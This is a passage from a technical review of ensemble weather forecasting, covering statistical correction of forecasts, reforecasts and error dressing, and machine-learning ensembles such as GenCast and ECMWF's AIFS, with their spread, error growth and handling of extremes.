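Correcting each member's bias separately made the pressure forecasts slightly worse, because it pulled all the members towards the observed average and so towards each other. The regression reduced the root-mean-square error of the mean pressure forecast by 9 per cent compared with the raw ensemble. For temperature, the regression's intervals are twice as wide as the raw ones. Some of the extra width comes from the difference between a station and a grid box, which c accounts for along with everything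 else the ensemble leaves out. The corrected spread therefore describes the uncertainty of a thermometer reading rather than of the grid-box average.

The 40-day window was probably a slightly favourable choice, since Gneiting and colleagues had compared windows of 19 to 62 days on the same 39 days. But the scores hardly changed between 30 and 45 days, so the advantage must be small. Shorter windows left too few cases, and longer ones mixed seasons with different biases. Maximum likelihood, the classical fitting method, gave almost the same CRPS but wider intervals, because it heavily penalizes a few very bad forecasts. ECMWF tried several correction methods for forecasts at weather stations and got the best results from this regression for every variable.

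A bell curve suits rainfall and two-peaked distributions badly, so for such variables forecasters have to transform the data or fit a different curve.

### What a small d reveals

If spread and error are unrelated in the training period, the fitted d falls towards zero and the forecast has the same width every day. This happened in the test for the 40 days before 25 May 2000, when the fit for pressure gave d = 0.00 and c = 5.74, a standard deviation of 2.4 hPa regardless of the ensemble's spread. The correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was only 0.11 over those days, compared with 0.33 for January to June as a whole. The five members' forecasts for Hope Airport in British Columbia ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 hPa. The regression's two-thirds interval was about a third as wide, from 1007.3 to 1011.9 hPa, and the observed pressure fell inside it.

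The ensemble's spread may still have held useful information, because forty days is a short training period and the spread was distorted. Three of the five members started from NCEP analyses and were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. When Gneiting and colleagues allowed only positive or zero weights, two of these three received zero weight. They then calculated the variance from the remaining three members, and d, the coefficient on the ensemble variance, was above zero on most test days.

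Small ensembles lower d even when nothing is wrong with them, for the reason that flattens the relationship between spread and error. In Spaeth and Roberts's medium case, with the average variance set to 1, a least-squares fit for a perfect ensemble of 11 members gives

variance = 0.83 + 0.26 × (ensemble variance).

A fitted d of 0.26 is therefore no sign of a poor ensemble at that size.

### Scaling the members one by one

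Regression leaves a bell curve at each place and discards the members. A centre that wants to keep them can correct each one. Let z_k be the departure of member k from the model's climatological average, and z̄ the average departure of all the members. Member-by-member correction replaces z_k with

κz̄ + λ(z_k − z̄).

The factor κ stretches or shrinks the departure of the ensemble mean, and λ does the same to the scatter around it. Johnson and Bowler derived values for both factors in 2009 from two conditions. The corrected members must vary from date to date as much as the real weather, and they must correlate with the ensemble mean as well as the real weather does. This gives

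κ = ρσ_o/σ_m and λ² = (1 − ρ²)σ_o²/σ_s²,

where σ_o is the climatological standard deviation of the truth, σ_m that of the ensemble mean, ρ the correlation between the two, and σ_s² the average ensemble variance with divisor N.

These factors make the spread equal to the error of the mean for any number of members. But a reliable ensemble of N members should have a squared error R = (N + 1)/(N − 1) times its variance, so the formulas give small ensembles too much spread. Roberts and Leutbecher kept the first condition and replaced the second with the correct ratio R. They found

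κ = (σ_o/σ_m) × [ρ + √(ρ² + R² − 1)] / (R + 1),

and λ then follows from σ_o² = κ²σ_m² + λ²σ_s². For a very large ensemble R is 1, and both versions agree.

Suppose that a perfect ensemble has ten members and that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather have equal variance. A perfect ensemble needs no correction, so the factors κ and λ should both be 1. The new formulas give exactly 1 for both, but the old ones give κ = 0.91 and λ = 1.10, which makes the spread about 11 per cent too wide.

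The old κ gives the smallest squared error for the mean of those ten members, because shrinking the mean reduces its sampling noise. But if a centre estimates the factors from ten members and applies them to 50, whose mean needs shrinking by only 2 per cent, the corrected departures would be about 7 per cent too small and the scatter 10 per cent too wide.

Roberts and Leutbecher tested their version only on simulated data, including an ensemble whose spread was 1.5 times too wide, and it restored the match between spread and error. With real forecasts, the more likely weakness is that λ is the same every day. It multiplies the ensemble variance without adding a constant, like a regression with c = 0. If the members agree far too closely on one day, multiplying their tiny differences by 1.2 hardly helps.

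### Reforecasts

Forty days of training data are too few to correct forecasts of rare weather or forecasts several weeks ahead. An archive of operational forecasts is longer, but it mixes versions of the model, and every upgrade changes the errors. Centres therefore rerun the current model for past dates to produce reforecasts. ECMWF's reforecasts, for example, have 11 members and cover the past 20 years. *Combined dynamical and statistical forecasting of the Arctic Oscillation* (2004) used an early US set that had 15 members and covered 1979 to 2002.

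Every reforecast takes computing time from the daily forecast. According to Roberts and Leutbecher, forecasting groups disagree on how many members, years and starting dates their reforecasts should have. Adding dates helps most because each date supplies another outcome to compare with the forecasts, whereas another member only makes the existing forecast slightly less noisy. ECMWF pools all the reforecasts within a week of the current calendar date when it calculates the climate for its sub-seasonal forecasts. This gives a larger sample, but neighbouring starting dates share much of the same weather, so they are not independent.

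Using small reforecast ensembles is therefore a sensible way to save computing time, but regression coefficients fitted to 11 members give too little weight to the spread of a larger ensemble, like the slopes that Spaeth and Roberts calculated. The formulas of Roberts and Leutbecher avoid this problem for member-by-member correction because their κ and λ do not depend systematically on the number of members, so a centre can estimate them from ten-member reforecasts and apply them to a 50-member forecast.

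### Dressing a single forecast with past errors

A centre can also use the same records in place of an ensemble. Suppose the control forecast for Thursday noon is 14 degrees, and the archive holds 300 errors of earlier forecasts for the same lead time. Adding each error to 14 degrees gives 300 possible temperatures. Their average is a forecast corrected for bias, and their standard deviation estimates its typical error. Meteorologists call this dressing the forecast. It takes almost no computing, and *Combining dynamical and statistical ensembles* (Roulston and Smith, 2003) describes samples of more than 100,000 values as feasible in daily operation.

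A centre that replaced its ensemble with estimates from past forecast errors would still need reforecasts, but it would need fewer runs in total. One reforecast for today's calendar date in each of the past 20 years takes 20 runs a day. ECMWF's reforecasts for its 15-day system currently average 55 runs a day, and its two daily 15-day ensembles add another 102.

In its simplest form, dressing gives the same spread in every weather situation. To make the spread depend on the situation, forecasters can select past cases that resemble the present one. In an analogue forecast, they search the archive for the forecasts most like today's and use the weather observed on those dates as the sample. If forecasts of strong westerly wind and 14 degrees were usually followed by 12 degrees, the sample centres on 12, and its spread reflects how much the outcomes on those days varied.

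Good matches are hard to find. Suppose a match must lie within half a standard deviation of today's forecast in every feature, the features are independent, and today's forecast is close to average. In 20 years of daily forecasts, about 7,300 dates, we would expect around 410 matches on three features, 60 on five, and less than one on ten. If three features are each two standard deviations above average, we would expect only one or two matches. An analogue forecast can therefore use only a few features of the weather map, and it works worst on unusual days.

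### Networks that predict the error

Neural networks can use more of the map, because they learn from all past cases which features matter. They can learn state-dependent error in two ways. The first uses only outcomes. The network reads a forecast and returns a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

averaged over many past outcomes y. For any given input, this average is lowest when μ is the expected outcome and σ² the expected squared error, so the network can learn a spread without ever seeing an ensemble. The CRPS works as a training measure too.

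The second way is to train the network on the spread of past ensembles, which is a much less noisy target than squared errors. If errors follow a bell curve, a single squared error has a relative standard deviation of 141 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the variance of 50 members. One ensemble variance therefore gives about as much information as 49 squared errors about how the uncertainty depends on the weather. But a network trained on ensemble spread will reproduce the ensemble's faults, including any lack of spread.

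Scher and Messori (2018), in *Predicting weather forecast uncertainty with machine learning*, trained a network on past forecasts to estimate, from the initial state of the atmosphere, a single value for confidence in the medium-range forecast relative to what is usual for the time of year. It predicted uncertainty better than several other methods that need no numerical forecast, but less well than an ensemble. They thought the number of past forecasts was its main limitation. This is plausible, since the network has to learn from a limited archive how errors grow from any initial state, whereas an ensemble calculates that growth for each forecast from the model's equations.

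One compromise is to run the model only a few times. *Predicting Weather Uncertainty with Deep Convnets* (2019) reports neural networks that estimated the spread of a forecast from a small set of runs instead of dozens, with much less computation. Even a few runs give some information about how fast errors are growing that day.

### Corrected single forecasts against ensembles

Early comparisons generally favored ensembles over single forecasts. Toth, Zhu and Marchok cite several in which the ensemble had considerably greater economic value than a single forecast on a finer grid, for 500 hPa height from day 3 onwards. However, those studies corrected neither forecast, and a single forecast without an error estimate is a weak baseline.

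Roulston and Smith made the comparison fairer by dressing both the single forecast and the ensemble with past errors. An ensemble needs less dressing than a single forecast because its spread already represents part of the error, and adding the full past errors to every member would count that part twice. They therefore found the member of each past ensemble that came closest to the observations, and used only the errors of these best members. A poor member may happen to have the right temperature on day 4, so they judged closeness over the whole ten-day forecast.

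One study used ECMWF temperature forecasts for Tromsø, Heathrow, Frankfurt and Warsaw, taking past errors from February to December 1999 and testing on January to November 2000. It added each of 102 past errors to the single higher-resolution forecast, and two past errors to each of the 51 ensemble members, so both methods gave 102 values. One of the two scores was the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the 2-degree interval containing the observed temperature.

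At all four stations, the dressed ensemble was significantly better than the dressed single forecast on both scores beyond day 4. At 150 hours, it gave the actual temperature about 1.15 times as much probability at Tromsø and more than 1.4 times as much at Heathrow (as geometric averages). The difference was much smaller in the first days, because the ECMWF ensemble of the time had little spread at that range. Choosing the best member from the day-4 temperature alone made the dressing too narrow, and at day 4 the dressed ensemble was then in most cases worse than the dressed single forecast.

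Roulston and Smith ran the same test on a toy atmosphere with 40 variables. Their forecast model had only eight, so the forecasts contained model error as well as errors in the starting state. They dressed ensembles of 1 to 32 runs so that each ensemble had 512 values. Each doubling of the number of runs raised the average probability the forecasts gave to the actual outcome by about 7 per cent.

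The station test still favoured the ensemble in two ways. First, the single forecast's spread came from errors over the whole of 1999, so it was the same in January as in July, while the ensemble's spread could change with the season. Second, as in the betting game on Heathrow temperatures, the single forecast was not scaled back towards climatology, so it lacked the smoothing that Feng and colleagues say accounts for the ensemble's whole advantage.

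A fair comparison with the ensemble requires correcting the single forecast by regression. If a forecast has correlation ρ with the truth, the best linear correction leaves an error with standard deviation σ_o√(1 − ρ²), where σ_o is the climatological standard deviation. In the made-up example for a lead time of a week, the correlation is 0.65 for the control and 0.77 for the ensemble mean. With σ_o equal to 5 degrees and a constant spread for both, the average CRPS is 2.14 degrees for the corrected control and 1.80 for the corrected mean. Averaging alone would therefore lower the CRPS by 16 per cent, and smoothing the control over neighbouring places would recover part of that difference.

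Olivier Talagrand used past errors to turn single control forecasts into full probability distributions. Toth, Zhu and Marchok report, briefly and without numbers, that these distributions had less resolution than an ensemble without any statistical correction. Resolution is the ability of forecasts to separate occasions when an event happens from those when it does not. Correcting the ensemble would have done little for its resolution, because correction mainly makes probabilities reliable. The result contradicts the view of Feng and colleagues that the control has more resolution than anything derived from an ensemble. Toth, Zhu and Marchok left open in 2000 whether a single forecast could match the ensemble if its error estimate depended on the weather situation.

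The evidence so far favours ensembles from about day 4, but there is little evidence about the first two or three days, when a corrected control forecast may well be as good. This evidence comes from old systems, a few stations and one height field. A better comparison would apply the same regression to the ensemble and the control, using the season and the forecast's distance from climatology to predict the control's error.

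### Consistent maps and rare weather

Good forecasts for individual places can still combine into a poor forecast for a region. Regression treats every place, variable and lead time separately, and Gneiting and colleagues note that it does not reproduce the spatial patterns of real weather. Suppose ten towns each have a forecast with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the errors at any two towns have a correlation of 0.8. The average temperature of the ten towns then has a standard deviation of 1.8 degrees, but drawing a value independently from each town's bell curve would give 0.6 degrees. Ignoring such correlations in rainfall would also greatly understate the uncertainty of a flood forecast, because a river collects rain from its whole catchment.

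If the centre has an ensemble, it can fix this by taking as many evenly spaced values from each bell curve as there are members. It gives the highest value to the member that was highest there before correction, the second highest to the next, and so on. The corrected members then rise and fall together from place to place as the originals did. Member-by-member correction has a similar effect, since multiplying by a positive λ doesn't change the order of the members.

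A single forecast doesn't provide the correlations between its errors at different places and lead times. Roulston and Smith drew complete past error sequences from the archive, which preserves the correlations between lead times. Drawing whole error maps would also preserve the correlations between places, but the errors would come from different weather situations. For example, if a past forecast put a storm 300 kilometres too far west, its error map has pressure errors of opposite sign on either side of the storm, and adding that map to today's forecast may place those errors in the middle of a quiet high. Choosing a different set of similar dates for each region avoids this, but the errors then no longer match between regions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that samples made from past errors generally lack this coherence, and suggest that machine learning could supply it.

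Rare weather is harder to forecast from past errors because the record may not contain it. An event that occurs at a place once in 50 years has a one in three chance of appearing in 20 years of reforecasts. An analogue forecast cannot give a temperature higher than any in its archive. Regression can, but only by extending a straight line fitted to ordinary days. The weather model's equations don't limit wind and rain to recorded values, so an ensemble member can develop a storm stronger than any on record. But with only one or two cases in the archive, nobody can check whether the ensemble's probability and spread are right for such rare storms, and a correction fitted to ordinary weather may make the spread worse.

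Dressing also works in one direction only. Wang and Bishop (2005), in *Improvement of ensemble reliability with a new dressing kernel*, designed random additions for ensembles with too little spread, sized so that the average variance comes out right over a season. For an ensemble of K members, the noise needs the variance

Q = (mean squared error) − (1 + 1/K) × (average ensemble variance).

If the ensemble already has too much spread, Q is negative and adding noise cannot help. Q can also be positive when the ensemble needs less spread, as in the example with doubled departures.

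## Ensembles generated by machine-learning models

A machine-learning weather model learns to make the whole forecast from past weather, whereas statistical correction uses past errors to adjust an existing forecast. The model is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere, usually at two successive times, and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. It then uses its own output as input and repeats the step until day 10 or 15. Most of these networks are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather of past decades. The earliest ones made single forecasts, and changing their starting state was not enough to make ensembles with them.

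### Why a single-forecast network resembles an ensemble mean

A network trained to minimise squared error over many past dates learns to forecast something close to the mean of the possible outcomes, because the mean has the smallest expected squared error. If half of all similar situations brought no rain and the other half brought 20 millimetres, the network forecasts about 10 millimetres.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in forecasts for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. The maps from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's single-forecast network, were about as blurred as the mean of a 50-member ensemble, and more blurred 15 days ahead than one day ahead. GraphCast also forecast too little wind on average, as an ensemble mean does. The resemblance is only approximate, because DeepMind trained GraphCast on forecasts of up to three days,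 not on the error at day 10.

Starting such a network from perturbed states gives too little spread, partly because its maps vary too little. If only a tenth of the variance of some quantity is still predictable two weeks ahead, the correct spread is 95 per cent of the climatological standard deviation. The maps from a network that returned exactly the mean would vary from date to date with a standard deviation of only 32 per cent of the climatological value, and the spread among its runs could not exceed that. Overly smooth physics-based models have the same problem, but less severely.

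The networks also suppress many perturbations. Small random features in an analysis are mostly errors and contain almost no information about later weather, so the networks learn to ignore them during training. In *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025), the single-forecast network Pangu-Weather heavily damped random perturbations in its first step, whereas singular vectors grew from the start.

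Price and colleagues tried to make the best ensemble they could from GraphCast. They added perturbations from ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations, then smooth random fields with a correlation distance of 1,200 kilometres, and tuned the size of these fields for the best CRPS. The ensemble still had too little spread for almost all variables and lead times, and it beat ECMWF's ensemble on CRPS in only 27 per cent of comparisons, mostly at short range.

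### Sampling by diffusion

GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, generates each member by diffusion, the method behind many image generators. To train it, Price and colleagues took the change in the weather over 12 hours, added random noise of a known strength, and had the network estimate the original change from the noisy version and the two preceding weather states. A forecast runs this process in reverse:

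1. Draw a global field of strong random noise.
2. Let the network estimate the weather change hidden in the noise, given the two latest weather states.
3. Move the field part of the way towards the estimate, which leaves weaker noise.
4. Repeat until no noise is left. GenCast takes 20 rounds, which need 39 evaluations of the network.
5. Add the resulting change to the latest state, and start again with new noise for the next 12 hours.

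The training minimises squared error here too, but each member ends at one possible outcome rather than a blurred mean, because the noisy field gradually determines which outcome the member will have. In the example of rain that is equally likely to be 0 or 20 millimetres, a noisy value of 16 gives almost no information when the noise has a standard deviation of 80 millimetres, and the best estimate is 10.1. Once the standard deviation is down to 5 millimetres, a value of 16 almost certainly came from 20, and the best estimate is 19.8. Another member, with different noise, can end at 0.

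Price and colleagues still perturbed GenCast's starting states, adding perturbations from ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations to the main analysis, without singular vectors. Starting every member from the same analysis worked relatively well, but the perturbations improved the forecasts beyond the shortest lead times. Adding the extra random fields that had helped GraphCast made GenCast worse, except at the smallest amplitudes. Most of GenCast's spread evidently comes from the noise in each step.

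### Training on the CRPS

The other approach puts random numbers into the network and trains it directly on an ensemble score. For each past date, the network makes a few forecasts that differ only in their random numbers. With two members x₁ and x₂ and the outcome y, the fair version of the CRPS is

loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

The first part is the average distance to the truth, and on its own it would make the members identical. The second part is half the distance between the members, which lowers the loss when they disagree. Suppose the members scatter about the right mean with standard deviation s, the truth scatters about it with standard deviation σ, and both follow bell curves. The expected loss is then

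√(2/π) × √(s² + σ²) − s/√π,

which is lowest when s = σ. For σ = 2 degrees:

| Spread of the members, s | Average distance to the truth | Half the average distance between members | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.60° | 0° | 1.60° |
| 1° | 1.78° | 0.56° | 1.22° |
| 2° | 2.26° | 1.13° | 1.13° |
| 4° | 3.57° | 2.26° | 1.31° |

The network is trained on only one outcome per date, so it learns σ from many dates with similar weather. The fair version of the CRPS matters with so few members because the ordinary version halves the second part when there are two. The lowest loss would then be at s = 0.76 degrees, little more than a third of the right spread.

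#### ECMWF's version

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that became ECMWF's machine-learning ensemble. At every 6-hour step, the model draws independent random numbers for each ensemble member at every point of its internal grid, and uses them to change how it scales its intermediate results.

With two members, the fair score is zero whenever one member matches the truth exactly, wherever the other lies. If the truth and one member are both 12 °C, for example, the score is still zero when the other member is 40 °C. To avoid this, Lang and colleagues used a loss that combines 95 per cent of the fair score with 5 per cent of the ordinary one. By the same calculation as above, this loss is lowest when the spread is about 5 per cent too small with two members and 2 per cent too small with four.

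In training, all members start from the same unperturbed analysis, so the random numbers have to account for errors in both the starting state and the model. But Lang and colleagues started the members from ECMWF's perturbed states in their tests, which counted part of the starting error twice. If half the forecast error variance came from the analysis, counting that half twice would make the spread 22 per cent too large. They did find too much spread outside the tropics, especially in 500 hPa height. They attribute it mainly to the singular vectors, which ECMWF adds to make up for too little spread in its physics-based ensemble. Initial tests with a different perturbation amplitude gave a better match between spread and error.

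#### Functional generative networks

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Google DeepMind model that uses much less randomness. Each member draws only 32 random numbers per 6-hour step, and they act on the whole globe at once. Training minimises the two-member fair CRPS. To represent uncertainty about the network itself, DeepMind trained four networks from different random initialisations, and each supplies a quarter of the members. Every member starts from the same unperturbed ECMWF analysis.

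The loss scores each place and variable separately, so shuffling the members independently at every grid point would leave it unchanged but turn every weather map into a patchwork. Using only 32 random numbers to produce 87 million output values helps, because the network cannot then vary each place independently. Alet and colleagues suspect that modelling the links between places becomes the easiest way to lower the loss. For temperature, wind and other quantities averaged over areas 120 to 3,800 kilometres wide, the new model's CRPS was on average 8.7 per cent lower than GenCast's.

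Neither design fully solves the problem. The DeepMind model sometimes leaves a faint honeycomb pattern, matching the network's internal mesh, in humidity maps. An early version of ECMWF's model produced wiggly contours in 500 hPa height at long lead times. Lang and colleagues suppressed them by blurring the previous state before adding the forecast change to it. ECMWF has since replaced this step with a loss computed at several spatial scales.

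### Comparisons with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble

All three models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on CRPS for most variables and lead times:

| | GenCast | AIFS-CRPS | Functional generative networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test period | 2019 | February to September 2024 | 2023 |
| Members | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° | 0.25° |
| CRPS against ECMWF's ensemble | Significantly better in 97.4% of comparisons | Better for most variables, typically by 5 to 20% below the stratosphere | Better in 99.3% of comparisons, by 10.8% on average |
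| Spread against error | Close to 1 from day 2 or 3, too wide before | Too wide outside the tropics | Close to 1 at all lead times |
| Time for one 15-day member | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | Under 1 minute |

(Each time is for one specialised processor, of different types, so the times are only roughly comparable. The spread–error ratios include the correction for the number of members.)

Price and colleagues checked GenCast against ERA5 but ECMWF's ensemble against ECMWF's operational analysis, so the first comparison was not quite even. Alet and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2023 with a version of GenCast retrained on operational analyses, and checked both ensembles against the same analysis. GenCast was better in 96.5 per cent of comparisons, by 4.7 per cent on average. Its average lead was smaller, 3.7 per cent, after ECMWF refined its ensemble's grid that June.

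Checking against a single analysis still favours some ensembles at short range. All members of the DeepMind model start from the analysis used as the truth, so their spread and apparent error are both zero at first. ECMWF's members start some distance from it, as they should if the analysis is uncertain, and score worse as a result. Results against observations are therefore more convincing for the first day or two. Lang and colleagues also checked their forecasts against weather balloons and surface stations. At 0.25 degrees, their model was better than the physics-based ensemble for most surface variables. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days and worse towards the end, probably because the spread was too small by then.

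Lang and colleagues also ran a version with a grid of about 1 degree out to 46 days, from 260 start dates between 2018 and 2022. Much of its lead over the physics-based model disappeared when they removed each model's average error, and after about three weeks the two were very similar. It forecast the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a disturbance that travels slowly eastwards through the tropics, better than the physics-based model. Its spread for this phenomenon matched its error at all lead times, although it was trained only on forecasts of up to three days.

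A single processor that takes four minutes per member could finish a 50-member ensemble in under three and a half hours. Training takes much more computation, about a week on 128 processors for ECMWF's 0.25-degree model.

### Operational ensembles in late 2026

ECMWF and NOAA both run machine-learning ensembles every day, in addition to their physics-based ones.

ECMWF put its machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 replaced it on 12 May 2026. According to ECMWF's description of the upgrade, version 2 runs four times a day to 15 days ahead, with a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, more than three times that of the physics-based ensemble. All the members now start from the physics-based system's control analysis, so the spread comes entirely from the network.

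NOAA's AIGEFS, which went into operation in December 2025, is based on GraphCast. NOAA retrained GraphCast on its own analyses and starts AIGEFS from the states of its physics-based ensemble. NOAA found that AIGEFS extended useful forecasts by about a day. According to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026), AIGEFS has 31 members and needs 9 per cent of the computing power of the physics-based ensemble.

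In NOAA's initial tests, the hybrid ensemble that pools these members with the physics-based ones consistently outperformed either ensemble alone. Doubling a reliable ensemble from 31 to 62 members improves the CRPS by only 1.6 per cent. Any larger gain would have to come from the two models making different errors, as in older multi-model ensembles.

Both centres still depend on physics-based models for the starting states. Lang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that forecasts started directly from observations were not yet better.

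### Growth of small perturbations

Single-forecast networks do not reproduce the atmosphere's rapid growth of small-scale errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) perturbed a network similar to Pangu-Weather by different amounts and measured the variance of the winds among the ensemble members. The smallest perturbations grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in a physics-based model with a 20-kilometre grid, but in the network, perturbations of every size grew at the same moderate rate.

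They trace the difference to the training data, which leave out small, fast features. To test this, they trained 12 networks of identical design on data of varying completeness from a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables well but did not reproduce the rapid growth. The network trained on the complete data did reproduce it, but its forecast errors were about seven times as large.

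The official versions of Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. With a 24-hour step, perturbations grew slowly and the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With a 1-hour step, small perturbations grew almost as fast as in the physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The faster growth and the shorter useful range may have different causes, though, because the 1-hour network also feeds its own errors back into itself 24 times as often. It produced more small-scale variance than ERA5 contains, and unlike in physics-based models, its perturbations did not always grow fastest where it rained.

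Some networks generate their own spread. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these, including GenCast and AIFS ENS, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 members each. The forecasts started on 26 June 2021, during strong thunderstorms over North America. At scales of about 4,000 kilometres and larger, the networks' wind spread soon matched that of the physics-based ensemble and then grew at the same rate. In all the models, the largest differences moved to larger scales with time.

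Chen and colleagues conclude that the four networks do not reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales, but their results show this clearly only for NeuralGCM, which combines equations for the large-scale flow with a network for the rest. At 400 kilometres, its spread started at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and never caught up. The other three had their full small-scale spread from the first output. So did the physics-based ensemble, because its starting perturbations are large enough at that scale. Since the spread had no room to grow, the test could not show how a very small error would develop in these three networks. The test also covered only one starting date.

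GenCast and AIFS ENS had a clearer fault in the energy of their winds. Over the five days, small-scale energy built up in both models, whereas it fell in the physics-based ensemble. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the random numbers, which in both models are independent from place to place.

The missing growth of very small errors may matter little for forecasts of a few days, since the errors in today's analyses are far larger. It matters more if someone uses a network to estimate how much forecasts would improve with better observations, because a network whose small errors grow too slowly would overstate the benefit.

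### Extreme and unprecedented weather

The networks forecast rare events well when their training data contain similar events. Price and colleagues measured how much money a user would save by acting on the forecasts, as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. For a user whose protection costs a hundredth of the possible loss, GenCast's tropical cyclone forecasts were worth 11 per cent more than those of ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead, 38 per cent more at three days and 106 per cent more at five. GenCast was also better for extreme heat, cold and wind in many cases.

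Alet and colleagues defined their most extreme events as values above the 99.99th percentile for the place, calendar month and time of day, based on 24 years of data. Each threshold comes from only about 720 values, so it is practically the highest of them. Their model did as well as GenCast for heat and better for wind. The comparison used a measure of value that assumes each user, after seeing the results, picks the best probability at which to act. It therefore shows that the forecasts can distinguish dangerous days from others, but not that events given a probability of 5 per cent happen 5 per cent of the time.

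An event that sets a local record may still resemble weather a network has seen elsewhere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe networks that handled regional extremes by learning from similar events in other parts of the world, and cite a study of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024. They list failures on events with no counterpart anywhere in the training data among the networks' known weaknesses. They also cite *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Whether the missing small scales contribute to the networks' poorer forecasts of these extremes is an open question.

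### When the spread comes from past errors

A physics-based ensemble gets its spread from the growth of errors in the initial conditions, with some tuning and added noise. If its spread matches its error, that is some evidence that it represents the sources of error properly. CRPS training adjusts a network until its spread matches its error in the training years. A match in a later year shows that the errors of that year resembled earlier ones.

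A learned spread can still change with the weather, because the network processes the whole weather map before it applies its random numbers. Training on the CRPS is also safer than tuning noise until spread equals error. In Dirkson and Buehner's example with doubled departures, minimising the CRPS would push a network to halve the departures rather than add noise.

The published results do not directly show how well the learned spread predicts which days will have large forecast errors. They give spread and error averaged over a whole test period, which hides day-to-day differences, and the CRPS, which depends much more on the ensemble mean than on the spread. The newer DeepMind model beat GenCast by 6.5 per cent in CRPS and by 5.8 per cent in the error of the mean, so most of its gain in CRPS probably came from the mean. Sorting the forecasts by spread, as Leutbecher and Palmer did for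 ECMWF's ensemble in 2006, would test this directly.

A network's spread also reflects the quality of the analyses it was trained on. In May 2026, ECMWF had to upgrade its machine-learning ensemble on the same day as its physics-based system, because version 1 of the machine-learning ensemble performed worse when it started from the new physics-based system's analyses. Version 2's training had included experimental analyses from that system.

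Retraining does not help with changes from one day to the next. If a satellite fails, the members of an ensemble of data assimilations drift further apart because fewer observations constrain them, and forecasts that start from them begin with a wider spread. GenCast, as Price and colleagues tested it, would include this wider spread in its perturbed starting states. A network that starts every member from one control analysis would produce about the same spread as when the satellite was working.
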